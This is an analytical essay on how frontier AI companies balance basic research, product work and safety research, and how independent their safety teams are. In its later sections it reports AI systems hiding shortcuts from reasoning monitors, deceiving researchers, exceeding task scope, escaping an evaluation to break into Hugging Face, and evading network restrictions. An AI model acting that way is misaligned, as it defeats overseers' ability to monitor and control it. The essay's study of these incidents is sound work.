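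Zeki also describes a "net loss" in language and multimodal models, because 19.2 percent of leavers specialised in them, compared with 15.6 percent of joiners. But if DeepMind was hiring two people for each one it lost, it gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 who left. It was also expanding in robotics and in machine learning for science, which would be surprising if the company were giving up science for Gemini, its main family of models.

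### Google DeepMind holds back papers

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. They had to wait six months to release "strategic" papers on generative AI, and often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher who could not imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" for general use now. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. Most language models use this design, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it.

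The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation* (2025). Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that some of them said the company had held back work that made Google's models look bad, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Withholding research on a rival's weaknesses protects no trade secret, so competition can't have been the only motive. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing, and joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides* notes that it was publishing hundreds of papers a year.

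All this evidence concerns publication, and a company can only withhold research it has done. If DeepMind saw a commercial advantage in keeping its best findings secret, it had a reason to do more research that could produce such findings, and less reason to fund research that would help competitors as much as itself.

One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research organisation and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". In July 2026, the *Financial Times* found that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors within a year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and it won Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Zeki found that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors had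 left the company by August.

Only some of the reassigned authors went to projects related to Gemini. Others went to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that develops drugs. A scientist who moves from proteins to fusion is still doing science, although developing drugs is closer to product work than trying to predict the shape of any protein.

In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs DeepMind day to day, reports directly to Google's chief executive and doesn't have Hassabis's old title. Engineers told Nolan that DeepMind was becoming less separate from Google (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026). Google replied that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and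 research autonomy, and that Hassabis would concentrate on science and long-term strategy.

In November 2026, some DeepMind researchers also protested against contract clauses that barred them for life from criticising the company. Google said it didn't apply the restriction to former employees and had already removed it from new contracts, but the protesters wanted existing contracts changed too, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

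### Meta cuts FAIR

FAIR, Meta's group for fundamental AI research, was for years one of the industry's closest equivalents to Kelly's research department. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, founded it in 2013, and its researchers published freely.

In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. The cuts affected FAIR, its fundamental research group, as well as product and infrastructure teams, but spared a new team building the company's next large models. Alexandr Wang, the head of the division, told staff in a memo that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Meta didn't say it had stopped believing in fundamental research, but its choice of which team to spare suggests its priorities more clearly than the memo does.

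LeCun announced the next month that he was leaving to start a company. He had long argued that language models alone would not lead to human-level intelligence, and he wanted to build systems that understand the physical world, remember and plan. He said that some uses of this work overlapped with Meta's business but many did not, and that an independent company could spread the benefits further. Nelson gave much the same reason in 1959 for companies spending too little on basic research. LeCun also said that Meta would be a partner of the new company, so the break was not complete.

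Meta is still hiring researchers. Zeki found that it hired three for each one who left in 2025, and that about a fifth of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 joined Meta. But Meta lost an established group and a leader with a different idea of where AI should go. LeCun is now pursuing his questions at another company, so the range of research has narrowed at Meta but not necessarily in the field.

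### OpenAI moves its robotics researchers

OpenAI disbanded its separate robotics team in November 2026. The company told Fortune that this would speed up its work on robots, because its general models could already control them. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, writes that OpenAI's researchers began the year expecting to build on models like Sora, which had to implicitly represent some of how the physical world works in order to generate video. They then found they could apply GPT-6 Astra, a general model, directly to robots.

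*OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in an Nvidia study of simulated robots handling objects, an agent running GPT-6 Astra succeeded 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 51.0 percent for specialised robotics models. The agent relied on a setup built around Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (Song Sihang, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Huxiu, gives 66.3 percent for the model's direct output, which is still well above the figure for the specialised models.

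Real factories may be harder. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, pointed out that companies with robots on factory floors collect data there that general datasets can't reproduce. O'Shei added that a large model in a distant data centre may respond too slowly or lose its connection.

OpenAI also had financial reasons. It reportedly lost $10.9 billion from operations in the third quarter and was preparing for a possible stock market listing in early 2027. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had told staff the year before to give up "side quests", and the company had since dropped Sora to free up computing power for work more likely to make money. It could have wanted both faster progress and lower costs.

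In the new structure, OpenAI's robotics researchers joined the main research team under Mark Chen, while the applied robotics and hardware teams went to a separate division under Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. This brought robotics research closer to research on OpenAI's main models but put it further from the people who build the robots, so research and development didn't simply merge. Kline and Rosenberg would have worried about this separation, because the hardware team may now be the first to see what the researchers most need to know.

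OpenAI closed an earlier robotics team in 2020. Song describes how the company set out in 2016 to build a robot that could do basic housework, and by 2019 had a robotic hand that could manipulate a Rubik's Cube. The researchers trained the hand's control program in simulation, varying friction, weight and other conditions so that it would work on a real hand. OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba later said the company closed the team because there was too little robot data and other methods were a more efficient route to human-like AI.

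In hindsight, closing its robotics group worked for OpenAI, because the language models it pursued instead can now control robots. This suggests that closing a research group isn't always a loss to science. But nobody could have been sure of the outcome in 2020, and a company that concentrates on one approach has fewer alternatives if it fails. The industry is still trying several approaches. Google DeepMind has released models specifically for robots, and the robot maker Figure plans to use up to 100,000 chips to train its own.

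It is too early to judge whether the reorganisation has sped anything up. Within a day of the news, an OpenAI engineer said that 15 robotics jobs were still open, out of more than 800 at the company (Zhong Chen, 2026, *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队*). Also in November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*). Altman aims to show OpenAI's own humanoid in public for the first time in 2027.

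Much depends on what the robotics researchers do in their new team. In Interconnects, Lambert advises keeping long-term research out of model teams but still within the research organisation, because he thinks long-term goals are fragile and a training team needs to be isolated from everything except its model. OpenAI will be following this advice if the researchers form a protected group under Chen. If they instead join the teams preparing the next release, they will probably find it hard to work on anything that takes longer.

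### When a model does the mathematics

The mathematics OpenAI published in October 2026 looks like strong evidence that basic research is thriving at frontier AI companies. The 722 manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Few of these problems have an obvious use, and OpenAI gave the results away.

The OECD defines basic research by its purpose, so whether this was basic research by OpenAI depends on why the company did it. OpenAI may have wanted new theorems, or it may have wanted to test its model and show what it could do. Its page about an earlier result, in which its model settled a famous problem of Paul Erdős's in combinatorial geometry, suggests both motives. The page quotes the mathematician Noga Alon, who called the solution "an outstanding achievement", and offers academic researchers free access to ChatGPT Pro.

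A demonstration that helps sell subscriptions can still produce knowledge, but the choice of questions also matters. When OpenAI presented scientific work done with GPT-5, an earlier model, it said that scientists set the agenda, chose the methods and checked the results. In the October work, the model mostly received a single prompt for each problem, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). The model had taken over much of the choice of method, but mathematicians had posed the problems, often decades earlier. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that OpenAI can answer basic research questions than that it employs people to pose them.

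A scientific study should also report its failures. After OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by its Astra model, eWeek complained in *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* that "the missing number is the denominator". Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had acknowledged that the company also tried other major problems without success, but the company didn't say how many. For the October work, Mowshowitz reports that the model had about 4,000 problems to try, so it solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them.

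Mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston argued that mathematicians' real job is to advance human understanding. The four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, was proved with the help of a computer, and the proof was controversial. Thurston thought the controversy arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

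Some of the new proofs seem to offer that. Alon praised the solution to Erdős's problem for using tools from algebraic number theory "in an elegant and clever way". In October, OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in the proof. Other mathematicians can study such a construction and use it elsewhere.

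When hundreds of manuscripts appear at once, understanding the proofs takes longer than producing them. The Xena Project reported in November that about 45 percent of the October papers came with code that a computer can check. This spares reviewers much of the verification, but someone still has to find the main idea in each proof and decide whether it matters.

It is less clear who will get credit for that. Houssard notes that academic careers still depend on publications, even in fields close to industry. A doctoral student can spend two years on a problem that someone else then solves with a single prompt, and explaining a machine's proof may earn less recognition than finding one. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, think universities can't compete with companies at the technological frontier and should put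 more effort into judging and curating knowledge. For mathematicians, that would mean accepting explanation and assessment as serious achievements.

Chesterman and Loy also worry that academics can't properly examine the proprietary models they increasingly depend on. Anyone can read the proofs in the October papers, for example, but only OpenAI's staff could study how the unreleased model found them. How a network trained largely on text comes to prove new theorems is a question for basic research. OpenAI may well be working on it, but outsiders can't tell from the publication of 722 mathematics papers.

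### Companies that begin with research

Some researchers have responded to commercial pressure by starting companies that put research first. OpenAI began this way in 2015, as a non-profit that promised to work free of any need to make money. It started selling access to a model in 2020, after concluding that it needed far more computing than donations would buy.

Safe Superintelligence made a stricter promise. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024 and said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. By November 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and still had no product. That month, Sutskever told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the plan might change, because superintelligence might take too long and because he had come to see value in letting the public experience powerful AI as it develops.

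Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati launched in February 2025, introduced a service for customising models that October. The company hadn't promised to hold off selling, and its first customers included researchers. Still, its example shows that a company full of researchers can have a product to sell about eight months after launching.

People from DeepMind have started several newer companies. David Silver, who led much of its work on game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence. The company raised $1.1 billion in its first round in 2026, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. In August, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to start Discovery Loop. Money on this scale can pay for years of research without customers, but investors expect a return and can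 lose patience sooner than a telephone monopoly did.

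## Whether safety research can be told apart from product research

Researchers who wanted to make AI safer helped invent one of the main methods for turning a language model into a product. A company can therefore do safety research and product research in the same experiment. This makes it hard to say how much safety research a company does, and even harder to put the people who do it in a separate organisation.

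### Training on human preferences

In reinforcement learning, somebody has to specify what earns a reward. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a well-cleaned table, and a robot that maximises a poor formula may not do what people want. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) linked this difficulty to worries about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals people don't share. They also hoped that solving the problem would make reinforcement learning useful for more tasks, so the work had both a safety motive and a practical one from the start.

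The researchers, most of them at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a program playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot. People picked the clip they preferred, and a second program learned to predict their choices by giving each clip a score, *r*. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is:

P = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

Some research serves both safety and products. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", a 2017 paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, addressed the safety problem of giving an AI system a goal that is hard to specify in code. People compared pairs of short video clips of a program's behavior, and a second program learned from their choices to score that behavior. The first program then learned to behave in ways that earned high scores. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated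 robot to do backflips. OpenAI later used the same general method to train ChatGPT.

OpenAI's Alignment team later used the method on GPT-3, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They called the resulting models InstructGPT and trained them in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
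2. Contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answers they would prefer.
3. The model from the first step answered more prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted its parameters to raise the scores.

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

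"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", a 2022 OpenAI paper, reported both a safety result and a product improvement. Many of the training prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI tested the models on prompts from other customers. The paper concluded that, for those customers, aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. OpenAI used the same basic method to train ChatGPT, which it released later that year.

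But a model that follows instructions better isn't always safer. InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful answers, but much more when the prompt asked for toxic ones. The contractors' preference for InstructGPT is therefore good evidence that it was more useful, but weaker evidence that it was safer.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

If the same training can make a model both safer and more useful, a company can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure how easily this could happen. It combined chat models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single capability score for each model, with the weights chosen to capture the largest differences between models. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results.

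They then ranked the models by capability and by safety, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80 percent.

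The table gives some of the results for chat models. A higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2 |
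| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. WMDP's correlation with capability is negative almost by definition, because models lose points for what they know.

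A safety result can still be useful when safety scores correlate highly with capability scores. A model that stops repeating medical myths will mislead fewer patients, even if it improved only because it was larger. Companies that can afford the largest models may also do the most safety training, which would make the two scores rise together even if capability did not improve safety.

Researchers can also hold model size and architecture constant. Preference scores usually rise with capability, but size can't explain why people preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, because both had the same architecture and number of parameters.

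The Brier score measures how well a model's stated confidence matches the facts, and lower is better. Ren and colleagues split it into a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as an already accurate model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is always 80 percent confident and is right 90 percent of the time. Its score is 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.10. Another model is always 60 percent confident and is right 60 percent of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24. The gap between the two scores mostly reflects accuracy. But if researchers teach the first model to be 90 percent confident, its score falls to 0.09 entirely because its calibration improved.

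Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, because training a better model is an easier way to raise the score. They also argue that if larger models will solve a problem anyway, safety researchers should work on something else. This is a good argument about priorities, but a company still has to make the model it sells now safe enough.

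Later studies separated safety from capability more carefully. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes honesty from accuracy by checking whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Across 27 models, the amount of computing used in training correlated with accuracy at 87.3 percent and with honesty at −59.9 percent. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) notes that on several benchmarks, agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. So as models become more capable, they probably improve more reliably at knowing what is right than at doing it.

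*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models with more knowledge were better at completing retail tasks, with a correlation of 60 percent. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −44 percent among 21 models but only −16 percent among 40. Results from small groups of models can be misleading. Two safety benchmarks appeared to trade off against each other among seven models, with a correlation of −64 percent, but the trade-off disappeared among 18.

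Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge differed in safety depending on which company made them. They had only a few models from each company and can't say what caused the differences. But the finding is some evidence that safety depends on developers' choices as well as on how capable their models are.

### How much company research concerns safety

Estimates of safety's share of research depend heavily on the definition of safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) classified 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI, or about 12.5 percent, as safety and reliability research. The papers came from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, so the 12.5 percent isn't the share for the companies alone. "Reliability" also covers work that any software company would do for its customers.

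*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* defines safety research more narrowly, as research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. One reader pointed out that it had found no papers on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is trying to cause harm. By October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had a section on AI control. A subject can evidently become part of a product's safeguards even if the company had published little on it before.

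*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covered 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by DeepMind. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. The decline at Anthropic may only mean that its product teams had started to publish more. A language model classified each item by its title alone. It might well have filed the InstructGPT paper under capabilities, because that paper's title mentions instructions and feedback but not safety.

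All these counts miss unpublished work, and companies have more reason to hide a better training recipe than a safety test. If a company does 10 safety projects and 90 others, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the others, safety makes up 10 percent of its projects but 40 percent of its papers.

Counting people avoids that problem. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of more than 11,000 staff. But Mentat criticises the count for leaving "safety" undefined. The count would also miss anyone who makes models safer as part of another job, and it doesn't measure how much computing power the safety staff can use.

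### A training accident at Google

Developers can also learn about safety when ordinary training goes wrong. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff or other programs can check it for signs of bad behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (earning the reward without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to this written reasoning. The model could then avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts.

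*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's report. Terms associated with shortcuts appeared 61 percent less often in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If the total then rose by 26 percent, it would have taken 126, about 46 silently and 80 openly. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by about a tenth. Anyone who monitored the model by searching for the usual words would have thought shortcuts had become rarer.

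In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, those words stayed about as common throughout. This is some evidence that the penalty caused the difference, but it is weaker than evidence from a designed experiment. Google analysed a run that already existed, and the two runs may have differed in other ways. One run of each kind also can't show how much the results vary by chance. The comparison Cheng quotes covers only the words, and the share of silent shortcuts matters more. A designed experiment would start several runs from the same checkpoint, penalise the reasoning in half of them and set the method for counting shortcuts beforehand.

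OpenAI deliberately penalised a model's reasoning in 2025. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), the model took fewer shortcuts but didn't stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned them. Both cases indicate that a penalty can teach a model to conceal shortcuts, but they differ on whether it makes shortcuts rarer. Models may leave things out of their reasoning even without such a penalty. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers slipped hints into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time, Naru News reports.

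Google's accident has one advantage over these experiments, since nobody chose the tasks to produce the effect. But it happened in a small run that was "not part of any production model", so it doesn't show that safety researchers need a product's training run to make such discoveries. They do need the product's training run, or the finished model, to find out whether the product has learned to hide its shortcuts. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning, so the finding is also directly relevant to how it trains its products.

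### Which safety work can stand apart

Shaping a model's behaviour is inseparable from making the product. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a team took a Gemini model that had only been pretrained and trained it on Gemini's own collection of example answers. Most of the model's safety-related properties seemed to come from these two stages rather than later ones such as reinforcement learning. The team warned that this might not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini. The same two stages also give the model much of its knowledge and teach it to answer questions, so Google can't hand safety training to a separate department.

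Evaluation is much easier to separate from product research, because evaluators need access to a model but don't have to train it. Wang and his colleagues, all independent researchers, tested up to 22 models using the same kind of access that software developers buy. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. A company might have been slower to publish that finding about its own products.

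An evaluation can still turn into product work if developers use it to choose between checkpoints. A good score is then weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. The test itself may also be poor. On one benchmark that Wang and colleagues examined, a program that labelled every record of an agent's behaviour unsafe would have outscored five of 21 models. Outside evaluators can keep some tests secret from developers, which is harder for a team that also trains the model.

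Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has a different purpose from product development but often needs the same materials. Only people with access to Gemini's training data could have done the DeepMind team's experiment. Auditors would likewise need Google's training logs to check the company's figures on shortcuts.

Safety judgements are less independent when they come from the people who shape a model's behaviour, because those people are partly judging their own work. A company can address this by having others judge the model, but not by moving those people out of product development. Evaluators, interpretability researchers and auditors could all work outside the company if it gave them enough access. For example, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Apollo Research wrote with researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces a way to measure which training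 pressures make a trait more common. Apollo, an outside evaluator, has also announced a pilot with OpenAI to move towards evaluations embedded in the company. That could give Apollo a much better view of training, but it would also make Apollo more dependent on the company it evaluates.

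## Who safety teams answer to and what they can stop

A safety team can work in a different building from the product team and still depend on it for money. Another can work in the middle of the research department and have the right to stop a release. Five tests give a better idea of a team's independence than its place on the organisation chart:

1. Reporting line: the people who judge a model don't report to anyone whose success depends on releasing it.
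2. Budget: they control their own money and computing, and nobody can take either away because a product needs it.
3. Access: they can examine models during training as well as afterwards, along with the training records.
4. Authority: they can delay or stop a training run or a release.
5. Publication: they can tell outsiders what they find, even if it embarrasses the company.

No employee could fully pass all five tests, because everyone at the company ultimately works for the business that sells the model. Passing one test can also make another harder to pass. A team that sits among the researchers may hear about problems early but be reluctant to object, and giving it its own managers and offices may mean it hears about them late.

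### Who paid NASA's safety staff

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. Safety staff depended for their funding on the shuttle programme managers they were supposed to check.

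While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers worried about the wing asked for pictures of it, but managers never obtained any. The board said the engineers had been required to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when normally somebody would have to prove it was safe. Safety representatives attended the meetings and said little.

The board wanted NASA to create a separate technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

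But the board also found that the engineers who studied the safety of the whole system worked too far from the mainstream engineers to have much effect on the design. Moving all of NASA's safety staff to a separate office would have ended their financial dependence on the programme, but it might have made them even more remote from its engineering.

An AI company would find it hard to copy the technical authority the board recommended. The shuttle's specifications didn't allow foam to hit it, but managers gradually came to accept foam strikes. An outside authority could have held them to the written rule. The rules for frontier models are only a few years old, and each company writes and revises its own.

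### OpenAI promises a fifth of its computing

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, moving its remaining members to other research groups.

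Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never provided the 20 percent and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. So the team failed the second test, even though one of its leaders had co-founded OpenAI and sat on its board until November 2023.

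The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI already had. If a company promised a fifth of its 1,000 chips and had 20,000 chips four years later, the promised 200 would be 1 percent of its total.

The same percentage came up again in August 2026, when Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models requires about 20 percent in extra computing. That is a substantial amount, and OpenAI appears to be providing it. But the computing needed for monitoring grows with the amount of research being monitored, and safety researchers can't use it for questions of their own. OpenAI could therefore spend heavily on safety and still leave its safety teams without a budget they control.

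### Safety moves into research

In December 2023, OpenAI adopted a framework for catastrophic risks that created a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI, 2023). Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the group consists of leaders from across the company. The group recommends what safeguards a model needs, but the company's leadership can reject its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

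OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in July 2026, as Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) cites Wired's report of a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Her title became vice-president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

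By the first test, the change made the safety teams less independent. The head of a research department may care less about release dates than a product manager does, but improving models is still a large part of the job. The two-task model suggests that this part of the job could crowd out safety, which is harder to measure.

The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Whether the team still exists matters because, under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the head of Preparedness is one of the few people who can formally propose changes to the company's rules on severe risks.

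Disputes like this are hard for outsiders to settle because the people who describe them choose what to disclose. A leaked memo contains what an executive wanted staff to hear. People who resign in protest are more likely to write about it than satisfied people who stay, and the company has an incentive to publicise when its safeguards worked. If safety staff argued against a release and lost, the public would probably learn of it only through a leak. The known cases may therefore include too many protest resignations and successful interventions, and too few objections that were overruled.

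### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence that a merged organisation can act on safety concerns comes from OpenAI, which had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

 Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported the decision.

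*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s fuller account of the tests. OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help, but in testing it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports Jain's more specific explanation that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within what the user had authorised and the other on reporting what it had done.

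A safety team that reported to a research executive produced an unwelcome finding, and the company acted on it and publicly explained why. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a merger always silences safety staff.

The delay is weaker evidence that the team could have forced the decision. Under OpenAI's framework the leadership makes the final decision, and outsiders don't know whether any executive wanted to go ahead. The argument for delay was also fairly easy to make, because the new model was worse in these respects than one already on sale. A model that was safer than its predecessor but still not safe enough would be a harder test. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay probably cost much less than cancelling a whole generation of models would have.

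OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny because in July one of its models had escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A cautious decision two months later may owe more to that breach than to the new reporting line.

### Who has to prove what

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before its public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a summary by a Japanese news site, reports that each review covers both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and the board's committee oversees them.

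That committee comes closest to the technical authority that the *Columbia* board wanted. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Its members don't run the research schedule, but they rely on other people to tell them about problems that could justify a delay.

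The company has also made it easier to stop a run. A central system called the Control Room can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers didn't write a stop function into their programs. In September, an agent in training got around the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. The time between the order and the stop was only part of the problem. The Control Room gives safety staff more independence if they can use it without asking a research manager.

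On the day it confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI.

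Safety cases would put the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, which is where the *Columbia* board thought it belonged. But if the same department both writes and accepts the case, worried employees may still have to prove that the model is dangerous.

Similarly, OpenAI staff can raise an embarrassing finding without being able to publish it. Any employee can nominate an incident for public disclosure, but when people disagree about disclosing it, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

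Companies can also change the rules themselves. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, as its Astra model approached the highest cybersecurity threshold. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company's reason was that a framework written mostly in 2023 didn't suit systems that could hack on their own. This is plausible. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" and said this required stronger safeguards. Still, NASA's managers also adjusted their idea of acceptable risk as they went along, and an independent authority could question each change.

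### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

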